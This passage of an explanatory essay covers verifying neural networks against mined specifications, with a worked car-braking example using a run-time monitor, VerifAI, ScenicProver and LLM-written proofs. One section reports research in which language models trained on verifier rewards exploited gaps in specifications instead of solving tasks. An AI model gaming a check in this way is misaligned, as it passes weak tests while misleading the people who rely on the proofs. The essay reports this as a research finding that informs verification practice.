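| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Guided by misclassified images | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

A shorter pattern gives a stronger theorem because it applies to more inputs. The coverage of the original patterns is less certain than the improvement. For digit 1, the 2022 paper reports that the original pattern covers 84% of inputs, while the 2024 paper reports 70%.

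Even a rule with good coverage is not a test of correctness, because its pattern describes the network's own state. A proof shows that the network outputs "0" whenever its inner neurons are in that state, even if the picture is not a 0. For example, the 2022 paper includes a test image that is labelled 7 but matches a verified pattern for 1.

A proof adds less when the chosen neurons are closer to the output. *Prophecy*, which mines similar rules with a decision tree, proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule concerns the last ten neurons, which are evidently the network's scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the score for every other digit except 9 to be below 1,800, which is almost the same as requiring the network to answer 5. A rule for the digit 2, based on the previous layer, was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, the verifier had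 excluded only six of the nine wrong answers.

### Larger networks

The networks in these proofs are small. The one tested against AutoSpec's rules had 15 hidden neurons, and the MNIST network had 1,024. Geng and colleagues also estimated patterns for 8,192 neurons of VGG-19, a 2014 image network. These patterns rejected every misclassified image the researchers generated to test them, but no verifier could prove anything about the patterns. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), which extracts logic rules from a network's internal representations, notes that earlier methods of tracing rules back through the layers typically work only on very small networks.

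Researchers have since tried verifiers on bigger models. The 2026 competition included VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, and two vision transformers. The transformers had to be unusually shallow, with two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of CIFAR10 images correctly. The tasks for all three networks concerned small changes to single images, not mined rules. The competition also has networks for databases and video streaming, similar to those that SpecTRA addresses, but their rules about prediction errors and monotonicity are handwritten.

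*Prophecy* has mined rules from a much larger model, CLIP. It extracted one rule for correct answers and one for incorrect answers from fewer than 500 images, with 263,168 neuron values per image. Both rules had 100% precision on the training images, but only 67% and 36%, respectively, on test images. With so many neurons and so few images, some neurons will separate correct from incorrect answers by chance. The researchers did not try to prove either rule.

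In large networks, mined patterns may be more useful as intermediate steps in a proof. Suppose an engineer wants to prove a handwritten requirement A ⇒ B, and a miner finds a pattern σ in a middle layer. The verifier can then prove A ⇒ σ on the first half of the network and σ ⇒ B on the second, and each task is smaller than the original. A badly chosen σ can only waste time, because the verifier checks both halves and the conclusion is still the engineer's requirement.

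### What a failed proof establishes

When a verifier finds a counterexample, the network violates the rule, but either the network or the rule may be wrong. AutoSpec's rules for beam management contradict the correct label for 57% of new items, so a network that labeled every item correctly would violate the rules on those items, and the verifier would correctly report the violations.

Somebody has to examine each counterexample to decide whether the network or the mined rule is wrong. In one counterexample from AutoSpec's experiment, the network predicted a steep fall in speed after four rising readings, and most people would blame the network. The paper doesn't report how many rules the network satisfied or how many counterexamples were real faults, so it is hard to tell how typical this one was.

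The verifier may also return an input that will never occur. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that most attempts to specify correctness depend on which inputs the network will receive. A box also contains many inputs that the network will never receive. Mined rules about the inputs could exclude some of these. If P includes the rule "arrival minus departure equals duration, within five minutes", the verifier cannot return a flight with impossible times.

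### What a successful proof establishes

A proof shows that the network obeys the rule everywhere in the region, including between the examples, so it excludes erratic behaviour such as the steep fall after rising readings. But if the network and the rule come from the same data, both may reproduce errors in that data. In AutoSpec's experiment, both came from the same throughput dataset.

Suppose that a bank's past decisions rejected almost everyone from one district, whatever their income. A decision tree trained on those decisions produces the rule "if the applicant lives in this district, reject", and a neural network trained on them learns to follow the same rule. The verifier then correctly proves that the network obeys the rule, but this only shows that the network discriminates consistently. Testing on held-out data from the same bank would not reveal the problem either.

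How much the proof adds depends on what the rule and the network have in common:

| Source of the rule | Shared with the network | Faults that a proof could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The network's training data | examples and labels | wrong or biased labels, missing situations |
| Older algorithms | often the situations in which both ran | mistakes that the older algorithms also make |
| The network's own neurons | the network itself | any class of pictures that the network consistently misreads |

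SpecTRA recorded the older video algorithms in the environment used to train Pensieve, so the recordings and Pensieve's training may lack the same unusual situations. But the algorithms' decisions come from their programmers' reasoning, not from Pensieve's training, so Pensieve's agreement with them is more informative than if both had learned from the same training.

AutoSpec argues that experts also learn from experience, and that their rules can be incomplete or wrong. That is fair, but an expert's mistakes are likely to differ from those in the training data. AutoSpec also proposes keeping only the mined rules that score well in evaluation. This removes rules that fit the data badly, so it would keep the rule about the district, which fits very well. A better remedy would be to mine the rules from a different source, such as another bank whose decisions do not have the same bias.

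Geng and colleagues defend using the network's own representation by arguing that a correct specification in pixels is unattainable. That is a good reason to use activation patterns to show how a network reaches its answers, but it does not provide an independent standard for judging those answers.

Chaudhary and colleagues offer their rules as "guidance rather than strict requirements". A network is supposed to outperform the algorithms it replaces, so it should sometimes depart from them. They suggest using the rules to compare networks that perform equally well. The small version of Pensieve did best by this measure, with 20 of the 30 rules disproved, compared with 28 for the large version.

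## Where mined specifications fit in building a verified system

Because a mined rule may be wrong, Verified AI gives mined rules a supporting role. Engineers write the main requirement for the whole system by hand and use mined rules to find out when they can rely on the learned part.

Seshia and colleagues propose a principle for each of their five challenges. Together, the principles suggest a design method with these steps:

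1. Write the requirement for the whole system instead of the learned component.
2. Find assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee the requirement.
3. Check those assumptions while the system runs, and switch to a simpler, verified program when one of them fails.
4. Score how well the system meets the requirement, and use the scores to search for failures.
5. Use the failures to retrain the learned component.

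Their example of a car that must keep a minimum distance from other objects shows how the steps fit together. The speeds and distances below are invented for illustration.

### A requirement for the whole car

Suppose a car approaches a stationary object at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The requirement Φ is that the car stays at least 2 metres away for as long as it is moving:

always (speed > 0 ⇒ distance ≥ 2).

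A neural network estimates the distance from camera images ten times a second. As soon as an estimate is 32 metres or less, a short program brakes fully until the car stops. Full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, so the car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. It also travels 2 metres between one estimate and the next. That leaves 32 − 25 − 2 − 2 = 3 metres for errors by the network.

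The proof assumes that no estimate exceeds the true distance by more than 3 metres. The last estimate before braking is above 32 metres, so the true distance is above 29 metres. When the car brakes a tenth of a second later, the distance is still above 27 metres, and the car stops more than 2 metres from the object. An estimate that is too low only makes the car brake early.

The proof needs the brakes to work, the first estimate to be above 32 metres, and the network's overestimates to stay within 3 metres.

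### Finding the assumption

Ideally, according to Seshia and colleagues, an assumption should be the weakest one that guarantees Φ. For a car approaching at a steady speed v, in metres per second, the weakest limit is

overestimate ≤ 30 − 0.1v − v²/16.

This gives 3 metres at 20 metres per second and almost 23 metres at 10 metres per second. A flat limit of 3 metres at all speeds up to 20 metres per second is stricter than necessary, but it is easier to check and to explain to a driver. Seshia and colleagues accept stronger assumptions for these reasons.

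Programs can also derive such limits. The method in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) first checks that the rest of the system is safe with perfect perception, then computes the weakest condition on the perception network's output that keeps the whole system safe. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) instead starts with a requirement on a model's output and mines a short signal temporal logic formula that describes the inputs for which the output meets the requirement. For the car, engineers could simulate many approaches with artificial errors in the estimates, and the miner should find a limit close to 3 metres.

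A miner has to balance soundness and informativeness, the terms used in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Briand and Isasi Parache, 2021). An assumption that allows no error is sound but almost never applies. Allowing up to 4 metres of error makes the assumption apply more often, but the car might stop only 1 metre from the object. On an industrial model, the paper's learned assumptions were close enough to the ones engineers had written to be of practical value.

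The network must meet the 3-metre limit. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* explains that proving it always does so is infeasible, because the network is complex and nobody has a good mathematical model of the sensor and its surroundings. The car cannot check the limit directly either, because it has no access to the true distance.

A mined rule can link the limit to something the car can check. Suppose the car also has a radar, and engineers record test drives on a track where a surveying laser measures the true distance. They mine these recordings and get the rule "if the camera and radar estimates differ by at most 1 metre, the camera overestimates by at most 3 metres", which they then test on held-out drives.

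### The monitor and the fallback

A run-time monitor compares the two estimates ten times a second. If they differ by more than 1 metre, the car ignores the camera and brakes fully until it stops.

The earlier proof also covers this fallback. The previous estimate passed the check and was above 32 metres, so the true distance was above 29 metres then and is above 27 metres now. The car therefore stops in time even if the camera has failed completely. Seshia and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement and cite the Simplex technique, which pairs a complex, error-prone module with a safe, formally verified backup.

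The car is guaranteed to satisfy Φ if the mined rule holds at every check and the brakes and starting conditions are as described. This guarantee still holds when the camera network makes errors, as long as the monitor catches them.

False alarms can also trigger the fallback. At ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would cause up to 36 emergency stops an hour, which is dangerous in traffic. Engineers could require three disagreements in a row before the car brakes, but the car would then travel up to 4 metres further, so the braking program would have to react at 36 metres instead of 32.

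Even a correct alarm may be unnecessary, because the car can still be safe when an assumption has failed. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) proves that the chance of the system being safe despite a failed assumption is at most e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is an error term for the model of the system and e₂ is an error term for the assumption. The paper also recommends splitting an assumption into parts that are easier to monitor separately.

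### If the mined rule is wrong 0.1% of the time

Suppose the mined rule fails for 0.1% of the estimates that pass the monitor. In these cases, the camera and radar agree, but the camera overestimates the distance by more than 3 metres. The proof is still valid because it only establishes what follows if the rule holds. How much safety the car loses depends on when the errors occur.

If the errors are independent, one wrong estimate matters only at the last check where the car can still brake in time, when the object is 27 to 29 metres away. The car then brakes a tenth of a second late and stops less than 2 metres from the object, which violates Φ but causes no collision. A collision requires a second wrong estimate immediately afterwards.

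But a neural network's errors often persist from one image to the next. If something about an object causes the network to misjudge it, the same error may occur in every image, and the car may never brake. The average can also hide where the errors are. If only 0.1% of estimates are made while the car is approaching an obstacle, the rule could fail for all of them and still hold 99.9% of the time.

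| When the errors occur | Worst result in a million approaches |
|---|---|
| Independently at each check | about 1,000 stops that are too close, and 1 collision at up to 20 km/h |
| Throughout 0.1% of approaches | 1,000 collisions, possibly at full speed |
| Only near obstacles, which supply 0.1% of estimates | 1,000,000 collisions |

Engineers should therefore measure the error rate per approach instead of per estimate. The 3/n limit for tests without violations means they would need about 3,000 independent approaches without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rule fails on at most 0.1% of approaches.

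The brakes can fail too. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, give a rule for combining such figures. If one component meets its specification with a probability of at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both do so with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If the mined rule holds on 99.9% of approaches and the brakes work on 99%, the car satisfies Φ on at least 98.9%. The brakes account for most of the risk, so making the mined rule more reliable would help very little.

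### VerifAI

Testing the whole car in a simulator can reveal failures that the assumptions don't cover. A score is more useful than a yes-or-no result for choosing what to test next. For Φ, the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 2 metres. A run that scores 0.3 was nearly a failure, so similar runs are worth trying.

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, describe the Berkeley group's toolkit for such searches. The user supplies a simulation of the system, a property to test and a description of possible scenes in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. VerifAI varies features such as the position and colour of each car, which are far fewer than the pixels of an image. It works in a loop:

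1. A sampler chooses a scene.
2. The simulator runs the scene and returns a trace.
3. A monitor scores the trace against a formula in metric temporal logic, a relative of signal temporal logic.
4. The program records any failure in a table with one column for each feature, and the sampler can use the score to choose the next scene.

In one case study, a simulated car had to drive around traffic cones and a broken-down car. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The formula required a minimum distance from the cones and a lane change that did not overshoot. VerifAI varied the positions and directions of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time.

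The search found that the network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange. The moving car changed lanes too late and hit it. Nobody had to write a specification for recognising cones, because the requirement on the whole car exposed the fault. The example also shows why errors may persist throughout an approach, since the orange car stays behind the cones.

In another study, researchers recreated a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a driver turning left hit an autonomous car. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. By varying the starting positions, they could work out how early a "smart intersection" would have to warn the autonomous car for it to reliably avoid the crash.

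A third study tested a network trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. The network failed in 38 of 1,000 simulations with different starting positions, pole lengths and weights. The study used the training score to guide its choice of simulations, so 3.8% does not estimate how often the network would fail in ordinary use.

Engineers can also mine rules from the table of failures. VerifAI can apply principal component analysis to the table or pick out recurring values, such as the colour orange. Engineers can then add similar scenes to the training data, or give the monitor a rule about the conditions in which the network fails.

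### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

A search that finds no failures doesn't show how reliable a system is. ScenicProver, a tool that Vin and colleagues built on Scenic, calculates a lower limit on the probability that a system meets its requirement. It combines evidence from proofs, simulations, and assumptions to which the user assigns a probability.

Their main case study closely resembles the car above. An emergency braking system has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera with a neural network, and it uses the median of their three distances. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the vehicle ahead is wide enough and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever distance the camera gives, because it always equals the radar or laser distance or lies between them.

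Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated scenes. A proof replaced testing in those scenes, so the tool tested only the other 65%. After eight hours, it could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, the lower bound was 91.55%.

This is still far from 99.9%, and the sensors and traffic were simplified simulations. The researchers also assumed that the brakes work with a probability of at least 99%, so the result could not have exceeded 99% no matter how long the tests ran. But the method shows where the remaining uncertainty comes from, and changing one component does not invalidate the evidence about the others.

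Vin and colleagues wrote the component specifications by hand. A mined rule could be used in the calculation as an assumption, with a probability and a confidence level from held-out data. However, the tool multiplies confidence levels on the assumption that all the evidence is independent, and the evidence for two rules mined and tested on the same drives is not. Adding the rules' risks of error is safe either way, and two risks of 0.1% still leave 99.8% confidence.

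### Reusing simulations

Every new route normally requires new simulations, which take time. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) adds a method to VerifAI that simulates each type of road once and combines the results. For example, it uses separate simulations of a straight road and an intersection to estimate how often a car obeys a rule when driving through one and then the other.

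Cars may reach the intersection at different speeds from those in the separate simulations, so the method weights each simulation. If 20% of cars leave the straight road fast but only 10% of the intersection simulations started fast, each of those fast simulations counts double. The method also carries over the state of the rule. For example, a car that has stopped once on the straight road enters the intersection with one stop counted.

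The researchers tested 28 combinations of routes and rules in a driving simulator, using 1,000 simulations for each road type. One rule forbids a car from driving very slowly for more than three steps in a row. On the route with a straight road and an intersection, the combined estimate was that cars obey this rule 70.7% of the time, while direct simulation gave 67.5%. Nearly all the other estimates were about as close, but one for a steering rule was off by 11.6 percentage points. The method works badly if few of the separate simulations start in the states cars actually arrive in.

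Some of the results are hard to reconcile. In direct simulation of a straight road followed by a random choice of curve, intersection or roundabout, cars obeyed the slow-driving rule 98% of the time. But if cars go on to the intersection a third of the time and obey the rule there only 67.5% of the time, the overall figure cannot exceed about 89%. The routes probably differed in some other way. Errors of several percentage points are acceptable early in a design but far too large for checking a limit of 0.1%.

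### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proving ordinary software correct now takes much less work. In their drone case study, Vin and colleagues used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to write the proofs in a few minutes. People had spent a significant amount of time writing the proofs for the braking system, which was about as complex. A computer checked both sets, so the drone proofs are no less reliable.

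In October 2026, Anthropic and a startup called Theorem did this on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had historically taken experts years.

The specifications required little new thought because engineers already test these libraries by fuzzing. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. A typical file of 18,000 processor instructions has about 33 lines of proof per instruction. The work also uncovered hundreds of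 bugs that fuzzing had missed.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover only 239 points at which the tests enter the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. Within these limits, they establish that the program ends normally, without a crash or a memory error.

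"Does not crash" means the same thing for every library, so nobody had to describe what each library is for. A library that never crashes could still decode every image upside down. Proving that a library does its job requires a specification of that job. Such a specification existed for zlib, a compression format with a published standard, and OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to it.

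### Programs that satisfy a weak specification

A weak specification does more harm when a model is trained to satisfy it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, rewarding them when the verifier accepted a program. In the first experiments, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended tasks.

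Such gaps arise easily. Suppose a specification for sorting requires only that the output list be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a verifier will correctly prove this. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Tan then removed tasks whose specifications were incomplete or easy to exploit. On the remaining tasks, with a training method that also let the models respond to the verifier's error messages, the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because both the tasks and the method changed, the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result came from exploiting gaps in the specifications.

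Mined rules are especially vulnerable to this problem because they describe regularities in examples and usually omit much of what people want. A mined rule that works well for checking a finished program may work badly as a training target. Likewise, if engineers rewarded the car's camera network for agreeing with the radar, the network could learn to copy the radar's errors, and the monitor would no longer detect them.

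### Specifications from tests alone

If specifications are hard to write, a language model might infer them from tests. Liu, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, tried this as an option for companies that don't want to show their source code to an outside model. The model receives the tests and a record of selected values before and after each test, and proposes a specification. A local program then checks the recorded tests and the code against the specification, though it follows each loop only a limited number of times. If it finds a violation, the model tries again.

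In their example, a test pays money into an account and checks only the new balance. In the record, a checksum also rises by 31 for every unit paid in. The model includes this in the specification, so unlike the original test, the specification would expose a later change that didn't update the checksum.

For 11 of 22 small programming tasks, a specification passed the checks, seven of them at the first attempt. Nine tasks failed because the specification used features that the checking program does not support, and two ran out of attempts. Since the checking program's limits caused most of the failures, better tools may raise the success rate.

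However, both checks test only whether a specification is too strict, so one that allows every result would pass. The researchers told the model not to write empty specifications, and they acknowledge that a specification's strength must be assessed separately. They also treat the existing program as correct, so if it charges the wrong interest, the inferred specification will require the wrong interest too.

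### Is specification the bottleneck?

AI can write proofs quickly because mistakes do little harm. If a language model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again, as Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025). A computer can also check that a specification is well formed and that known examples satisfy it, but not that it captures what people want. Cheaper computing therefore produces more proofs without making their specifications more appropriate. In Tan's models, a better optimiser finds more of the gaps between a specification and what people want.

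Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, draw the same conclusion from practice. They discuss a report that Claude had formalised a software package from a couple of short prompts and produced 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it does not establish that the code is correct. In their view, the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their argument does not depend on that interest. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but likewise warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

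Writing a specification can be slow even for experts with a clear goal. Tan mentions a project to check a major theorem by computer, in which a team of mathematicians took a month just to translate the statement of one intermediate result.

Specification is the main bottleneck for much ordinary software, but for systems with learned components, proof is also a bottleneck. Easier proof helps with the car's braking program, which is ordinary code. Engineers cannot yet prove that a large camera network estimates distances correctly, so even with a perfect specification they would have to depend on tests and a monitor for that part.

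### Requirements that resist formal statement

Some precise requirements cannot be expressed in a particular specification language. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) raises this issue for TLA+, a language for designing systems in which many things happen at once. A TLA+ formula, like one in linear temporal logic, describes one run at a time, so it can state that the car keeps its distance throughout a run, but not that it does so in 99% of runs. A language with probabilities can express the 99% requirement.

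A requirement that output "looks human" is harder to specify. Seshia and colleagues concede that a specification may be impossible to write if a task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a person judges whether a machine could pass for a human. People can make this judgement without being able to state a rule for it. Engineers could train a network to predict the judges' verdicts and use its output as the specification. But a proof would then show only that this network accepts another learned model's output, which the judges might still reject. Mined rules capture part of the requirement at best. For example, a program could use only chord transitions that occur in Bach's chorales and still write music that nobody would mistake for Bach's.

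One reply is to define the requirement by an experiment, such as "when 1,000 listeners each compare a generated chorale with a real one, no more than 550 identify the generated one". This requirement is precise and testable, but a computer cannot check it without the listeners, and a verifier cannot prove that future pieces will meet it without a reliable model of how people listen.

Specifying the whole system avoids the difficulty of formally defining a pedestrian, because the car recognises pedestrians in order to keep a safe distance from them, and engineers can state that distance in metres. A program that composes hymns or writes letters of condolence has no such measurable requirement, because its purpose lies in how people respond to the result. Engineers can still specify limits, such as the range of notes that a choir can sing, and leave the rest to human judges.
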